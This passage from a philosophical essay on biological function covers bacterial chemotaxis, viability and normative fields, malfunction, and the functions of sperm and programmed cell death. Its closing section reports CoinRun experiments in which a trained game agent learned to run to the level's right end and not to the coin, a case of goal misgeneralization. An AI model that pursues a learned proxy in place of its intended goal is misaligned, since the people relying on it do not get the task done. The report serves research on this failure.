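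The organizational theory keeps the first requirement and drops the second. The parts bring about the whole by maintaining one another, so no idea of the whole has to come first. Constraints are ordinary causes in that they channel processes. Together, they are also what the activity is for, because that activity sustains the conditions they depend on.

According to García-Valdecasas, the philosopher Evan Thompson thinks autopoiesis already gave Kant's natural purposes a scientific basis. García-Valdecasas himself considers the early version of autopoiesis more literally Kantian, because it placed purposes in the observer. He thinks Moreno and Mossio have moved away from Kant, since in their account an organism preserves a set of constraints and does not produce itself as a whole.

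The discarded requirement causes trouble when an animal changes its form. A tadpole breaks down its gills and tail, which had helped to keep it alive. If its organization is directed at maintaining itself, it is unclear why it should destroy working parts. Saying that the tadpole does this in order to become a frog would explain the change by a future state or by a plan. Bich and Derek Skillings reply that every stage is its own goal. As *With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes their view, the tadpole's organization at each moment determines the next change, and the animal has to stay alive throughout. An unbroken causal process links one organization to the next, and this process is what continues from tadpole to frog, rather than any particular part or function.

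This avoids backward causation, but it limits what the theory can explain about development. A tadpole that never became a frog, but grew large and stayed healthy in its pond, would be maintaining itself at every stage. A biologist might still say that its development had failed, but would need to base that judgement on something other than the tadpole's survival.

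## The swimming bacterium: success and failure measured against the limits of survival

A tadpole that stays healthy but never becomes a frog meets the only standard that its self-maintenance supplies. Closure can't provide enough detail for even that standard, because the parts of a cell either maintain one another or they don't, whereas a bacterium that is running out of sugar is alive but already in trouble. To determine how much trouble it is in and which of its activities help, a theory has to describe the limits within which the bacterium can live and how its condition is changing.

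### Runs and tumbles

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by turning several long filaments, each driven by a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line, called a run. When some of them turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a new and largely random direction. In a uniform liquid, a run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

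The cell finds sugar by changing how long its runs last. It works like this:

1. Receptors on the cell's surface bind sugar. The more they bind, the less they activate a signalling protein inside the cell.
2. That protein makes the motors turn clockwise. A rise in sugar therefore makes a tumble less likely, so the run lasts longer.
3. Meanwhile, enzymes slowly add small chemical tags to the receptors or remove them, which brings the receptors' activity back to its usual level. The tags act as a record of the concentration a few seconds ago.
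4. Once the concentration stops rising, the tags catch up and the cell tumbles at its usual rate again.

Suppose, to simplify, that the cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second and sets off equally often in each direction. Its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the sugar and 1 second away from it. One run each way, with two tumbles, takes 2.7 seconds and leaves the cell 10 micrometres closer. It therefore approaches the sugar at an average of about 3.7 micrometres a second without steering towards it.

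In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that the comparison is between the present and the recent past. They suddenly mixed bacteria into a liquid with more of an attractive chemical. The concentration was the same everywhere, so the cells had no slope to climb, but for a while they swam smoothly as if they were climbing one. After a sudden drop in concentration they tumbled, and in neither case did the place a cell would reach affect what it did.

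This explains how the bacterium gets to the sugar, but not why getting there counts as success. The same receptors and motors would work just as well in a cell that had no use for sugar.

### Alive, but on course to die

The missing standard could come from Ashby's essential variables. These are an organism's vital quantities, which in a bacterium include its energy stores and the pressure inside its membrane. The *viability region* is the set of states in which a system can continue to exist, and viability theory studies whether the system's dynamics keep it there.

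The boundary between life and death is too crude to measure success and failure by itself. If a part functions whenever the organism is alive, then, as Barandiaran complains, "There is no wrong that is not immediate death." Di Paolo introduced the idea of *adaptivity* in 2005 to address this. A system is adaptive if, when close enough to the boundary, it can distinguish tendencies that would take it across from tendencies that would take it back, and can turn the first kind into the second before it crosses. *E. coli* fits this definition only roughly, because the tags on its receptors record the sugar in the water, not the state of its own stores.

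In 2014 Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert built a model that shows what it means to be "on course to die". They coupled a very simple metabolism to a mechanism for climbing a food gradient. In the version that Barandiaran later adapted, two variables describe the cell's condition: the concentration of a central chemical, A, and the supply of food, F. If F stays below about 4, A always falls to zero, which counts as death in the model. If F is higher, A has a steady level and a threshold below it, like the strength of the toy candle flame. With F at 7, for example, A falls to the steady level if it starts above it and rises to that level if it starts between the two, but if A starts below the threshold, the cell dies.

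The model's viability region therefore has three parts:

- In the *safe* part (Barandiaran's word is "viable"), the cell will live indefinitely if the food supply stays as it is.
- In the *precarious* part, the cell will starve unless the food supply rises. A cell with A at 10 and F at 2 is here, although it is still well stocked.
- In the *terminal* part, the cell is alive, but no increase in food can now save it.

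The dynamics of the metabolism determine where these parts begin and end. There may be no safe part. If too much A makes the cell burst, and it bursts before A reaches the steady level, the cell can survive only by alternating between eating more and eating less.

### The change each state requires

Barandiaran and Egbert call the change that a precarious cell needs the *normative field*. In Barandiaran's 2025 version, the field gives, for each precarious state, the smallest constant change that would keep the system from dying. He specifies the smallest change because a norm concerns what the organism must do, though the organism may do more. He specifies a constant change because a hungry animal doesn't have to eat everything at once, as long as it starts soon enough. If the norm applied only at the last moment before starvation became inevitable, nobody could say that the animal had been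 doing badly before then.

A simple example shows how such a field works. Suppose a cell has a store of $S$ units and uses 1 unit a minute. It currently takes in $i$ units a minute, which is less than it uses, so its deficit is $d = 1 - i$. If its intake now rises at a constant rate $c$, the store after $t$ minutes is

$$S - d\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}c\,t^2$$

The store is lowest when $t = d/c$, and at that moment it holds $S - d^2/2c$. For the cell to survive, this has to be above zero, so $c$ must be greater than $d^2/2S$.

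| Store now | Intake now | Rise in intake needed (units a minute, each minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | more than 0.05 |
| 5 | 0 | more than 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | more than 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | more than 0.016 |
| 5 | 1 | none |

The requirement becomes stricter as the store runs down. If the cell's machinery cannot raise intake by more than 0.2 each minute, a cell with no intake and a store of 2.5 units or less is in the terminal part of its viability region, where it can no longer avoid death.

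The field describes what would happen later, but it follows entirely from the present store, the present deficit and the law that governs them.

### Too slow, absent or in the wrong direction

Barandiaran uses the normative field to separate three kinds of failure that are usually all called "malfunction". They are easiest to tell apart in traits that add a fixed amount all at once. For example, a cell might have a store of 10 units, lose 1 unit a minute, and have only one trait that can replace what it loses.

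| Trait adds per minute | Net change per minute | What happens | Barandiaran's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +0.2 | the store grows | functional |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | the cell dies after 25 minutes | subfunctional |
| 0 | −1 | the cell dies after 10 minutes | nonfunctional |
| −0.3 | −1.3 | the cell dies after about 7.7 minutes | malfunctional |

The subfunctional trait works in the right direction but too slowly, and the malfunctional one makes things worse. A trait that does nothing fails only when the system needs it to act. Comparing the times to death also identifies the most serious failure, something critics of the selected effects theory wanted a theory of function to do.

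Barandiaran's short definition of proper functioning needs a small correction. It requires only that a trait's operation be positively correlated with the normative field. The trait that adds 0.6 meets this condition because it pushes the store in the required direction, but he rightly calls it subfunctional. Proper functioning must therefore also require enough speed.

In a real organism many parts affect the same store, so it is harder to say which has failed. If a bacterium takes in too little sugar, its uptake channels may be too slow or it may be swimming in the wrong place. Barandiaran suggests changing one part at a time, within the range physically open to it, to see whether that alone would correct the shortfall. If the channels are already working at their limit, the swimming is at fault. If an inhibitor is blocking them, the channels are at fault, and the investigator can then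 ask why the enzyme that normally neutralizes the inhibitor is missing.

A part's failure may also be hard to detect because another part compensates for it. If one kidney is damaged, the other grows and filters more blood, so the total filtration rate may be normal. Barandiaran argues that the damaged kidney is still dysfunctional, because the extra work gradually scars the healthy one and so brings the person closer to the limits of survival. This is a good answer when the strain eventually does harm, but it is less clear what he should say about a patient whose healthy kidney copes with the extra work until she dies of something else.

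The method also relies on knowing what each part could do. A hole in a heart limits how much it can pump, just as the inhibitor limits the channel. To say that the heart could do better, we have to imagine it without the hole, and we probably base that picture on other hearts. The normative field shows how much blood the body needs without a comparison to other hearts, but finding the faulty part may still require one.

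Lucky benefits are a problem here too. Barandiaran imagines a farmer who unconsciously gives brown-eyed rabbits more food because they remind her of an old girlfriend. He denies that attracting the food is a function of the eyes, because an effect is functional only if the organism's other traits rely on it. But if a rabbit grew so large on the extra food that its organs came to need it, its brown eyes would seem to meet this condition.

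### A clash with the body's own regulation

Saborido, Moreno and Mossio had already proposed a different organizational theory of malfunction. As Barandiaran explains it, a part malfunctions when it does enough to maintain the organism's current arrangement but fails to adjust when the organism's regulation requires a different arrangement. In an emergency, for example, the nervous system speeds up the heart, and the coronary artery, which supplies the heart muscle, has to widen. An artery that cannot widen enough is malfunctioning, but it keeps its function because it still carries the blood the heart needs at rest.

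Barandiaran thinks this theory is too narrow and more complicated than it needs to be. His objections concern three kinds of case.

A stiff artery may supply slightly too little blood even at rest and do damage over several years. The body has sent no regulatory signal for a change, so by the definition the artery is not malfunctioning. Defenders could say that it fails to meet the resting body's needs, but because they treat having a function as all or nothing, they would then have to say that the artery has no function at all, although it still carries most of the blood.

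Regulators can also fail, and this objection to the theory seems decisive. If the nervous system doesn't respond to danger, the artery never receives a signal that it could fail to follow. Under the theory, the nervous system would be malfunctioning only if a higher regulator had signaled it to act, and there can't be a higher regulator at every level. For example, a mutant *E. coli* without the enzyme that adds tags to its receptors hardly ever tumbles, so it cannot steer. Its regulation, which the theory uses as its standard, is itself broken.

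The remaining objection is that most regulation does not switch an organism from one arrangement to another. A cell may switch to different enzymes when lactose replaces glucose, but heart rate and hormone levels mostly change by degrees. This objection is weaker because a defender could treat each level of activity as a separate arrangement.

Saborido and colleagues have one advantage. They take their standard for the artery from a signal the body actually sends, whereas a normative field is calculated, and nothing in the organism has to register it. Barandiaran accepts this, saying that a heart's pumping has effects but the norm it satisfies does not. Christensen and Bickhard's complaint that historical functions have no effects of their own therefore seems to apply to his norms too. But unlike historical functions, normative fields must be the same for two physically identical animals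 in identical surroundings, even if their ancestors differ, so Swampman's heart is subject to the same norm as Davidson's.

### Swimming towards a false lure

In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals closely related to nutrients even though it can barely use them. If a hungry cell follows one of these while its stores run down, its swimming does not increase its intake. By Barandiaran's definition the cell is malfunctioning, because its movements do not correlate positively with the normative field, even though its receptors, tags and motors all work normally.

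Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024) describe this case better in *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function*. They say an organism makes a *mistake* when it does something that threatens its ability to act effectively in its environment. A malfunction requires damage, disease or a breakdown that leaves a part unable to perform its function. A hen that sits on a golf ball and a fish that takes the bait are making mistakes, but neither is malfunctioning, because hens and fish have no ability to tell the difference. They also distinguish "mere failures", things that happen to an organism, such as an avalanche crushing it.

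Animals can learn to avoid some mistakes. A frog that jumps too late at an insect can time its next jump better, whereas a hen apparently cannot learn to reject golf balls. Malfunctions can also cause mistakes, as when a colour-blind person picks the wrong fruit. But not every mistake is a malfunction, since a healthy fish can bite a hook.

Barandiaran can adopt this distinction by using his own method for finding the faulty part. If every part of the bacterium is doing as much as it can in the circumstances, no part has malfunctioned, although the whole cell is failing to get what it needs. Its swimming is then a mistake by the standard of the normative field.

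Oderberg and colleagues regard effective action as "irreducibly and objectively normative" and explain it in terms of health, survival, reproduction and flourishing. They do not derive this standard from physical facts, so they can stay neutral between theories of function, and they see a continuing role for selected effects. For the same reason, their account cannot explain where biological norms come from, which Barandiaran at least tries to do.

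### Why an attractor does not settle who survives

In the cases so far, every cell heading for a living attractor reached it, but a cell can also cross a limit of survival and die on the way. In *Viability Space Decomposition*, McShaffrey and Beer (2026) developed a method for working out which starting states lead to such a death.

The simplest model cell contains two chemicals. Each is made from its own kind of food and speeds up production of the other, and both decay. The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1, and it bursts if the two add up to more than 20. It has one living attractor, at about 13.8 of the first chemical and 4.7 of the second, a total of 18.5.

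Two cells each start with 10 units of the first chemical. One has 5 units of the second and settles at the attractor. The other has 9 units of the second, for a total of 19, and also heads toward the attractor, where its total would be 18.5. But its large supply of the second chemical makes the first increase faster than the second decays. According to McShaffrey and Beer's equations, the total reaches 20 after about four units of time, and the cell bursts. An ordinary map of basins of attraction would put both cells in the same basin, although only one survives.

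To find the missing border, McShaffrey and Beer look for a state where the cell's path just touches the limit without crossing it and then leads to the attractor. In this model the point is at 14.8 and 5.2. They run the equations backwards from there to trace every state that leads to it, and these states form the border. Cells that start on one side survive, and those that start on the other side burst. Running the equations backwards is only a way of calculating the border for a cell that moves forwards in time.

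A second border separates states by cause of death. If both chemicals run low, the cell dies as soon as either reaches 0.1. The border consists of the states from which both would reach 0.1 at the same time. Together, the borders divide the whole viability region by outcome. Simulations from a million starting states produced the same division.

McShaffrey and Beer then let the cell move along a line with one food at each end. Unlike *E. coli* in the account above, this cell responds to its own condition and always moves towards the food for whichever chemical it has less of. They ran a million simulations at each of nine positions, but these missed two small lethal zones that the calculated borders revealed. In a third model, two cells influence each other. The first dies if it is alone, whatever state it starts in, but both can survive indefinitely together, so whether its state is safe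 depends on its neighbour as well as on itself.

These results limit any theory that identifies success with heading for an attractor, because the route matters too. A trait may be needed only to keep the cell within the limits of survival along the way. For example, a trait that removed some of the second chemical could save the cell with 9 units without moving the attractor.

The method doesn't explain why the limits are where they are, because the modellers chose 0.1 and 20. It also works most neatly when the dynamics are deterministic. If they are random, some disturbance will eventually carry every cell over a limit, so the borders are no longer sharp. It is then more useful to ask how long a cell is expected to survive than whether it is safe.

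### Goals that come and go

An attractor does not determine what counts as an error either. Barandiaran and Rama point out that if an agent's goal is whatever state it ends up in, it can never fail. The final goal of every living thing would then be to die. Goals also disappear once they are met, whereas a system that reaches an attractor stays there, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl.

Barandiaran and Rama therefore treat goals as transient attractors, each within a larger network of goals. They compare behaviour to a ball rolling over an elastic blanket. The slope guides the ball, but the ball also changes the blanket's shape, as can other parts of the system. The agent corresponds to this whole system rather than to the ball alone.

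For behaviour to be goal-directed in their sense, it must have three features:

1. The goal shapes the behaviour from the start. Someone who happens to find a 50-euro note while out walking was not walking in order to find it, though she does bend down in order to pick it up.
2. The agent can correct for disturbances and can try another method if it meets an obstacle.
3. The way the behaviour ends depends on the goal. After success, the agent moves on to something else. After failure, it tries again, changes its method or gives up and turns to a different goal.

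Suppose someone at a party wants ginger ale. If there is none in the fridge, she may try a shop and then a café. If every attempt fails, she may settle for another drink, because the ginger ale was a means to enjoying the party. A washing machine stuck on one programme also keeps going, but the state of the clothes doesn't affect what it does next.

This account helps somewhat to distinguish a goal that an agent abandoned from one it failed to reach. Someone who gives up on ginger ale and asks for iced tea is still pursuing the larger goal, so the account can treat the switch as a change of means. The account is harder to apply when she simply stops. Barandiaran and Rama mention frustration, regret and relief as traces of an abandoned goal, but these seem to presuppose the mind that the theory was meant to help explain.

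Barandiaran and Rama also discuss a bird that flies to a breeding ground ruined by climate change. They say the attractor still shapes the flight because it belongs to the interaction between the bird and its surroundings, not to the place alone. This is a possible answer to Okasha's salmon. But if the bird can never reach the state, the theory needs an account of what makes that state an attractor, and they do not give a precise mathematical definition.

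Barandiaran and Rama think the norms for these goals come from an animal's habits rather than directly from survival. The habits form a network that maintains itself, because each habit becomes stronger with use and makes others possible. An action goes wrong when it fails to fit with the other actions and goals that depend on it. Their main example is an experiment with infants 8 to 12 months old. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches, but after a delay of a few seconds the infant reaches for A again. Infants who sat for the earlier trials do much better if they stand for the last one, which suggests that the mistake comes partly from a habit of reaching in one posture. The mistake isn't fatal, so the limits of survival are a poor way to explain what went wrong.

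*E. coli* probably has no goals in this sense. It corrects its course, but when it reaches the richest spot it keeps running and tumbling instead of switching to another activity. We can still judge its swimming by what the cell needs to stay alive.

### Health as the capacity to change

If survival depends on staying within limits, health might seem to mean keeping the body's condition constant. In the twentieth century Walter Cannon introduced the word *homeostasis* for the processes that keep features of the body, such as temperature and blood pressure, within a survivable range. Cyberneticians later modelled these processes on the thermostat, which has a fixed target value, or setpoint.

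In *Homeostasis and Health* (2025), Bich and Menatti argue that medicine has relied too heavily on the thermostat model, which makes health look like a stable state and change look like something to resist. Because an organism has to change its internal workings with the time of day, the season and its stage of life, they understand health as the capacity for adaptive change.

Bich and Menatti warn that looking for setpoints can mislead doctors. In a healthy person, certain cells of the pancreas release the hormone glucagon when blood sugar is low, which makes the liver release glucose. In type 1 diabetes, these cells may release glucagon when blood sugar is already high, raising it further. Bich and Menatti explain that the high sugar directly impairs the cells, an effect that a simple diagram of feedback around a setpoint leaves out. The reflex that holds a patient's blood pressure at an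 unhealthy level raises a related problem.

Even so, change can't be the standard by itself, because tumours change too, and some become resistant to drugs. Bich and Menatti describe healthy change as change that keeps an organism viable, so the limits of survival still determine what counts as healthy. They reject the idea that each internal variable should stay at, or return to, a fixed value.

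The cell with the leaking store shows why the capacity matters. Suppose one cell can take in at most 1.2 units a minute and another can take in up to 2. Both survive while they lose 1 unit a minute. If a change in the water raises the loss to 1.5, only the second can replace what it loses. The first was working properly before the change, but it had less room to adapt. Barandiaran similarly suggests that some illnesses shrink the range of states from which an organism can recover, even though every part still meets its current norm.

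### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has made a much more general claim about stability. His *free-energy principle* is, roughly, that any system which persists while remaining distinct from its surroundings can be described as if it were pursuing the states it expects to be in. Here "expects" means only that these states are probable for a system of that kind, as being in water is for a fish, not that the system thinks ahead.

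Friston measures how unexpected a state is by its *surprise*, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the state's probability. A state with a probability of 0.99 has a surprise of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of about 6.9. A system that stays within a small range of states keeps its average surprise low. It usually cannot calculate its surprise directly, so the theory uses another quantity, *free energy*, which is never smaller than the surprise. If a system reduces its free energy by changing its internal states or acting on its surroundings, it lowers the upper limit on its surprise. A bacterium that swims back to water of a suitable acidity can be described this way.

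The principle doesn't need backward causation, since the system's present state drives what it does and the probabilities summarize how it behaves. But it doesn't provide a norm. The ball in a shaken bowl, already a problem for Bauer's theory, would count as pursuing the bottom. For a patient with long-standing high blood pressure, high pressure is the probable state, and a return to a healthy level would be surprising. A defender could take the probabilities from healthy people instead, but would then need another way to decide who is healthy. Friston compares his principle to general principles of physics, which describe how systems move and don't rank outcomes. On that reading, it is a method of description that applies to both healthy and unhealthy organisms.

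Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer raised a further objection in 2022. The principle assumes that the probabilities of a system's states settle into a fixed pattern, but organisms change the rules by which they operate. States normal for a tadpole are not normal for a frog. To describe the animal as pursuing its expected states throughout, we would have to calculate the probabilities over its whole life cycle, which would make losing its gills as expected as having them.

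## Bee stings, sperm and programmed cell death: functions that do not preserve their bearer

A tadpole survives losing its gills and tail. A worker honeybee that stings a bear usually dies, because her barbed sting catches in the bear's skin and tears out of her abdomen as she pulls away. Sperm do nothing to keep a male alive, and a man who makes none can live as long as anyone else. Most cells in a healthy body carry enzymes that can take the cell apart.

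Stings, sperm and these enzymes all seem to have functions. The selected effects theory can account for them because it makes a trait's function depend only on which past effects led selection to favour the trait. Earlier sperm fertilized eggs, and bodies that got rid of damaged cells left more offspring. Neander's definition also includes effects on relatives, so a worker's sting can have a function because earlier workers' stings protected their mothers, the queens.

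The organizational theory gives a trait a function only if the trait helps maintain the organization that maintains it. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, explain why sperm seem to fail this test. A father's body makes sperm, but they don't help maintain it. They help produce a child's body, which didn't make them.

### Earlier repairs

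In 1998 Gerhard Schlosser proposed that a trait has a function if its effect is needed, by some complicated route, for a trait of the same type to appear again. This covers both a heart, which continues to exist because it pumps blood, and a sperm, which leads to new sperm in another body by fertilizing an egg. Schlosser thought the difference didn't matter. Craig Delancey disagreed in 2006 and proposed separate definitions for traits that sustain themselves and traits that give rise to others of their type. Saborido and colleagues want to avoid this "splitting account" because a single definition would be simpler if it worked.

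Christensen and Bickhard had instead enlarged the system by counting species and reproductive lineages as autonomous, so that sperm can serve a function for the species. Delancey replied that a species has no clear boundary or stable form, and that its own organization doesn't obviously make it a single thing. Saborido and colleagues find this criticism persuasive and look for a solution that doesn't depend on species.

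### One organization in two bodies

Saborido and colleagues' solution starts from the fact that even a single animal needs time to maintain itself. Breathing benefits the lungs within seconds, while eating may take days to benefit the stomach. Meanwhile, the animal replaces some of its material and may change its shape. If we counted each stage of its life as a separate system, one system would make a trait and a different one would benefit from it, so nothing would maintain *itself*. They therefore treat the stages as a single organization, provided that each inherits its organization from the last through an unbroken material connection.

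They argue that a parent and child meet this condition too, and so together form a longer-lasting system. For sperm, it works like this:

1. The father's body makes the sperm and keeps them alive.
2. One of them fertilizes an egg, and some of the father's material becomes part of a new organism.
3. The embryo grows into a body whose heart, lungs and other organs again maintain one another.
4. If the child is a son, his body makes sperm in turn. If the child is a daughter, this has to wait for a grandson.

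The arrangement of organs that depend on one another outlasts both the father and the sperm, existing first in the father and then in the child. The sperm help maintain this arrangement by carrying it into a new body, and the arrangement maintains the supply of sperm by making more. Saborido and colleagues say that looking at one organism or at both is only a question of "zooming". The longer system, which includes both organisms, is a particular chain of bodies rather than a kind of animal.

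This solution weakens the link between functions and what an individual needs to stay alive. Infertility doesn't bring a man closer to the limits of survival, so those limits can't explain why a doctor calls it a failure. It counts as a failure only relative to what the longer-lasting system needs.

### Does this turn the theory into a historical one?

In *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, Artiga and Martínez argue for the claim in their title using the semen of a donkey alive today. On the organizational account, the semen has a function only if the organization produces it partly because semen helps to keep the organization going. But this donkey's semen hasn't done anything yet, so the contribution must have come from the semen of earlier donkeys. The account then explains a trait by what its predecessors did, as etiological theories do.

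They add that the same reasoning applies to hearts. Without hearts, there would have been no line of donkeys to produce new hearts. If the lineage determines what semen is for, they see no principled reason why it shouldn't also determine what hearts are for. All functions would then depend on the past, and the organizational theory would lose its main advantage over its rival, which is that in its account functions make a difference now.

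Artiga and Martínez also object that no single discharge of semen helps to maintain itself. The same thing could both maintain the organization and be maintained by it only if the semen of many generations were literally the same semen, even though hearts in different donkeys are different hearts. They call this way of counting "outlandish". It seems even odder for behaviour. Greylag geese make calls that stop their young from trying to fly too early, and the calls do nothing for the parent. On this way of counting, a goose's call and her daughter's call years later would be the same call.

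Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, accept that their theory is etiological in Wright's broad sense, since it explains why a trait is there by what it does. But they deny that it has to refer to the past. The heart keeps the lungs going, and a little later the lungs keep the heart going. These events form a circle only if we treat the earlier and later heart as the same heart and ignore when each event happens. Closure, the mutual dependence of the parts, is therefore a pattern that we describe without reference to time.

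Mossio and Saborido say the same about sperm. The longer system has the same members as a lineage, but it is described only as parts that depend on one another, not as parents and offspring. The pattern may take a long time to observe, but a trait doesn't need a record of past success to have a function, and it could even perform that function only once in the history of life. They leave open whether a father's semen and his son's are one thing or two things of the same type.

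They can leave it open because the theory has only ever required successive enzyme molecules to fill the same place in the organization, not any individual molecule to maintain itself.

Their answer about time is less convincing, because a description that leaves out dates still needs events to make it true. For a heart, these events are at most minutes apart. For the donkey's semen, the nearest complete circle runs through either the semen that fathered this donkey or semen that a future son might make. If it runs through the father's semen, the function depends on history. Using the son's semen doesn't involve backward causation, because it concerns only how we classify the donkey's semen, but the function would then depend on whether the donkey happens to have a son. A theorist could appeal instead to what the semen can do now, but this is very close to Bigelow and Pargetter's propensity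 theory.

Swampman's heart has a function as soon as it has supplied itself with blood. But no earlier sperm helped to produce him, so his sperm have a function only if we count what they may do later or are able to do now.

The argument about hearts is easier to resist. A theorist can say that a trait's function depends on the smallest system that the trait helps maintain and that maintains the trait in turn. For a heart, that system is the animal itself, and for sperm it is the parent and child together. Even the functions of sperm would not have to be selected effects. In a line of identical donkeys with no rivals, selection would have nothing to favour, but the sperm would still carry the organization from one generation to the next. So the theorist can still base the heart's function on the present, or at least the very recent past, but can't do the same for sperm without appealing to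 their abilities.

### A cell that takes itself apart

Biologists call the most familiar kind of programmed cell death *apoptosis*. Holt asks whether the organizational theory can give a function to caspase-3, one of the enzymes that carry it out:

1. A signal from inside or outside the cell activates a series of enzymes, including caspase-3.
2. Caspase-3 cuts a protein that has been holding back another enzyme, one that destroys DNA.
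3. The freed enzyme breaks up the cell's DNA. The cell shrinks and, with the help of caspase-3, falls apart into small packets.
4. Other cells swallow the packets without the inflammation that accidental cell death causes.

Programmed cell death removes about 10 billion cells a day from an adult human, which balances the production of new ones. It also separates the fingers of an embryo and removes cells with damaged DNA. Caspase-3 destroys the cell but helps to maintain the body, so the obvious solution is to define its function by its contribution to the body's stability.

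Holt finds several problems with this. Montévil and Mossio hold that a single cell has too little effect on the body to count as one of its constraints, so a single molecule of caspase-3 would seem to have no function. If caspase-3 works for the body, it is also unclear why we should say the wall around a cell works for the cell. Her main objection is that an enzyme that destroys itself can't be part of a circle in which it maintains itself. She therefore recommends Delancey's two definitions, though she accepts that one enzyme leading to another of its type is not a causal loop.

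The last objection depends on a stricter requirement for caspase-3 than the theory sets for other enzymes. One cell's caspase-3 disappears with the cell, but the body it protected keeps making caspase-3 in new cells. Caspase-3 therefore helps to maintain the body that makes it, in a circle that runs through successive molecules and closes within a single lifetime. Choosing the smallest system in which the circle closes also deals with the wall, because the wall helps to maintain the cell that makes it and caspase-3 does not.

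But a mutation might produce a protein that blocks caspase-3, and the cell might then start a tumour. The protein keeps the cell alive and the cell keeps making the protein, so by the same rule the protein has a function in the cell. The theorist can say, as Bickhard would, that the protein serves the cell and harms the patient. That is true, but facts about stability don't explain why a doctor should call the cell defective rather than call the body a threat to it, so the body must take priority for some further reason.

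A honeybee colony maintains and regulates itself much as a body does, which makes the sting less of a problem than it first appears. The queen lays eggs, some workers feed the larvae, and others drive off raiders. The colony then raises new workers with new stings. The bees also warm the nest when it gets too cold and cool it when it gets too hot. Mossio and Saborido allow that their theory could apply to social organizations. If it does, the sting has a function because it helps maintain a colony that, within its own lifetime, produces new stings.

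Some single-celled green algae also destroy themselves, though they have neither a body nor a colony to preserve. Holt describes research in which an alga's death helped surrounding cells of its own species but harmed those of a different strain. Selection can favour the trait because it benefits relatives that carry the same genes. Treating parent and offspring as a single self-maintaining system doesn't help the organizational theory, because the dead cell leaves no offspring. The theory would have to treat related cells scattered in a pond as such a system, even though they may hardly depend on one another.

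### A parasite's trait in a mouse's brain

Capraru raises a related problem about parasites. Suppose the single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* changes a mouse's brain and behaviour in a way that spreads the parasite. It might, for example, make the mouse less wary of cats, in which the parasite reproduces sexually. The change doesn't help the mouse survive or preserve the pair of mouse and parasite, which ends when a cat eats the mouse. Yet the function of the change is plainly to spread the parasite. Capraru thinks the organizational theory must deny this unless its defenders modify it just to handle this case.

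The longer system that Saborido and colleagues proposed for sperm offers a possible answer, since the parasite produces the change in the mouse and the change helps the parasite's line to continue. The trait is inside the mouse rather than the parasite, but the theory's conditions require an organization to produce and maintain a trait, not to contain it. A spider builds its web and lives on what it catches, and it would be strange to deny the web a function because it is outside the spider's body.

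This answer raises a problem, because the mouse's own body keeps the altered brain alive. The same tissue then belongs to two organizations, and what counts as success in one is failure in the other. Holt notes that parasites depend on their hosts but not the reverse, so the pair doesn't maintain itself as a whole. She concludes that a host can serve ends outside itself. The mouse's boldness would then have a function, but its purpose would be extrinsic to the mouse, even though nobody designed it.

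### Whether a lineage is stable in the way an organism is

Saborido and colleagues argue that reproduction is itself a form of self-maintenance, and the most common one. If a system of chemicals makes its components faster than they decay, it grows and eventually divides. For example, a system that gains 5 per cent an hour and loses 4 per cent will double in about 70 hours. If a system makes its components more slowly than they decay, it falls apart. It would last without reproducing only if the two rates were equal, which they consider very unlikely.

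But equal rates don't have to be a coincidence, and a system can hold itself steady without multiplying. The toy candle flame held steady because its burning levelled off as it grew. An adult animal likewise makes more blood after losing some, until it has replaced the loss.

A system can also multiply without holding its lineage steady. Suppose that each member of an asexual population has an even chance of leaving two offspring or none. The average is one, so a large population stays roughly the same size. But the chance that a particular individual's line still exists is 0.5 after one generation, about 0.30 after three and about 0.14 after ten, and keeps falling towards zero. When most of a line has died out, nothing makes the survivors more fertile to compensate. The stable equilibrium of the hawks and doves belonged to the whole population, not to any line within it.

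*Conserving Functions across Generations* limits heredity to functional parts that depend on one another and assigns everything else that stays the same across generations to the environment, rather than to the organism's organization. A cave used by many generations of bats would presumably belong to the environment. The restriction is sensible, but it doesn't give a lineage any tendency to recover from a disturbance.

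The comparison works best for a bacterium that divides in two, since each daughter starts with about half of the parent's enzymes and membrane. It is much weaker for animals. An animal's heart and lungs need each other throughout its life, whereas a child needs its father's sperm but the father doesn't need the child. The dependence goes both ways only if we treat the child's body as a continuation of the father's. Individual bodies, rather than the lineage, recover from disturbances, and the lineage continues because they pass on this ability. So if organizational theorists say that sperm "maintain" a lineage, they are referring to successful descent, which historical theories also use to explain the function of sperm.

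## Trained artificial agents: what each theory counts as their functions and goals

Engineers can record every reward that a trained artificial agent receives, whereas nobody recorded the history that gave sperm their function. Even with such a record, the agent's functions and goals are not easy to identify, as a simple video game shows.

### A coin at the right-hand end

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to control the character. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program adjusts the network so that it earns more of a numerical reward. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The network trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. In all of them, the coin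 was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching the coin ended the level.

After training, the character reliably reached the coin. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the character still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, where a system keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

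The character sometimes hits a coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar network and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The network got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The researchers think the small difference may come from the trained network's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the character jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

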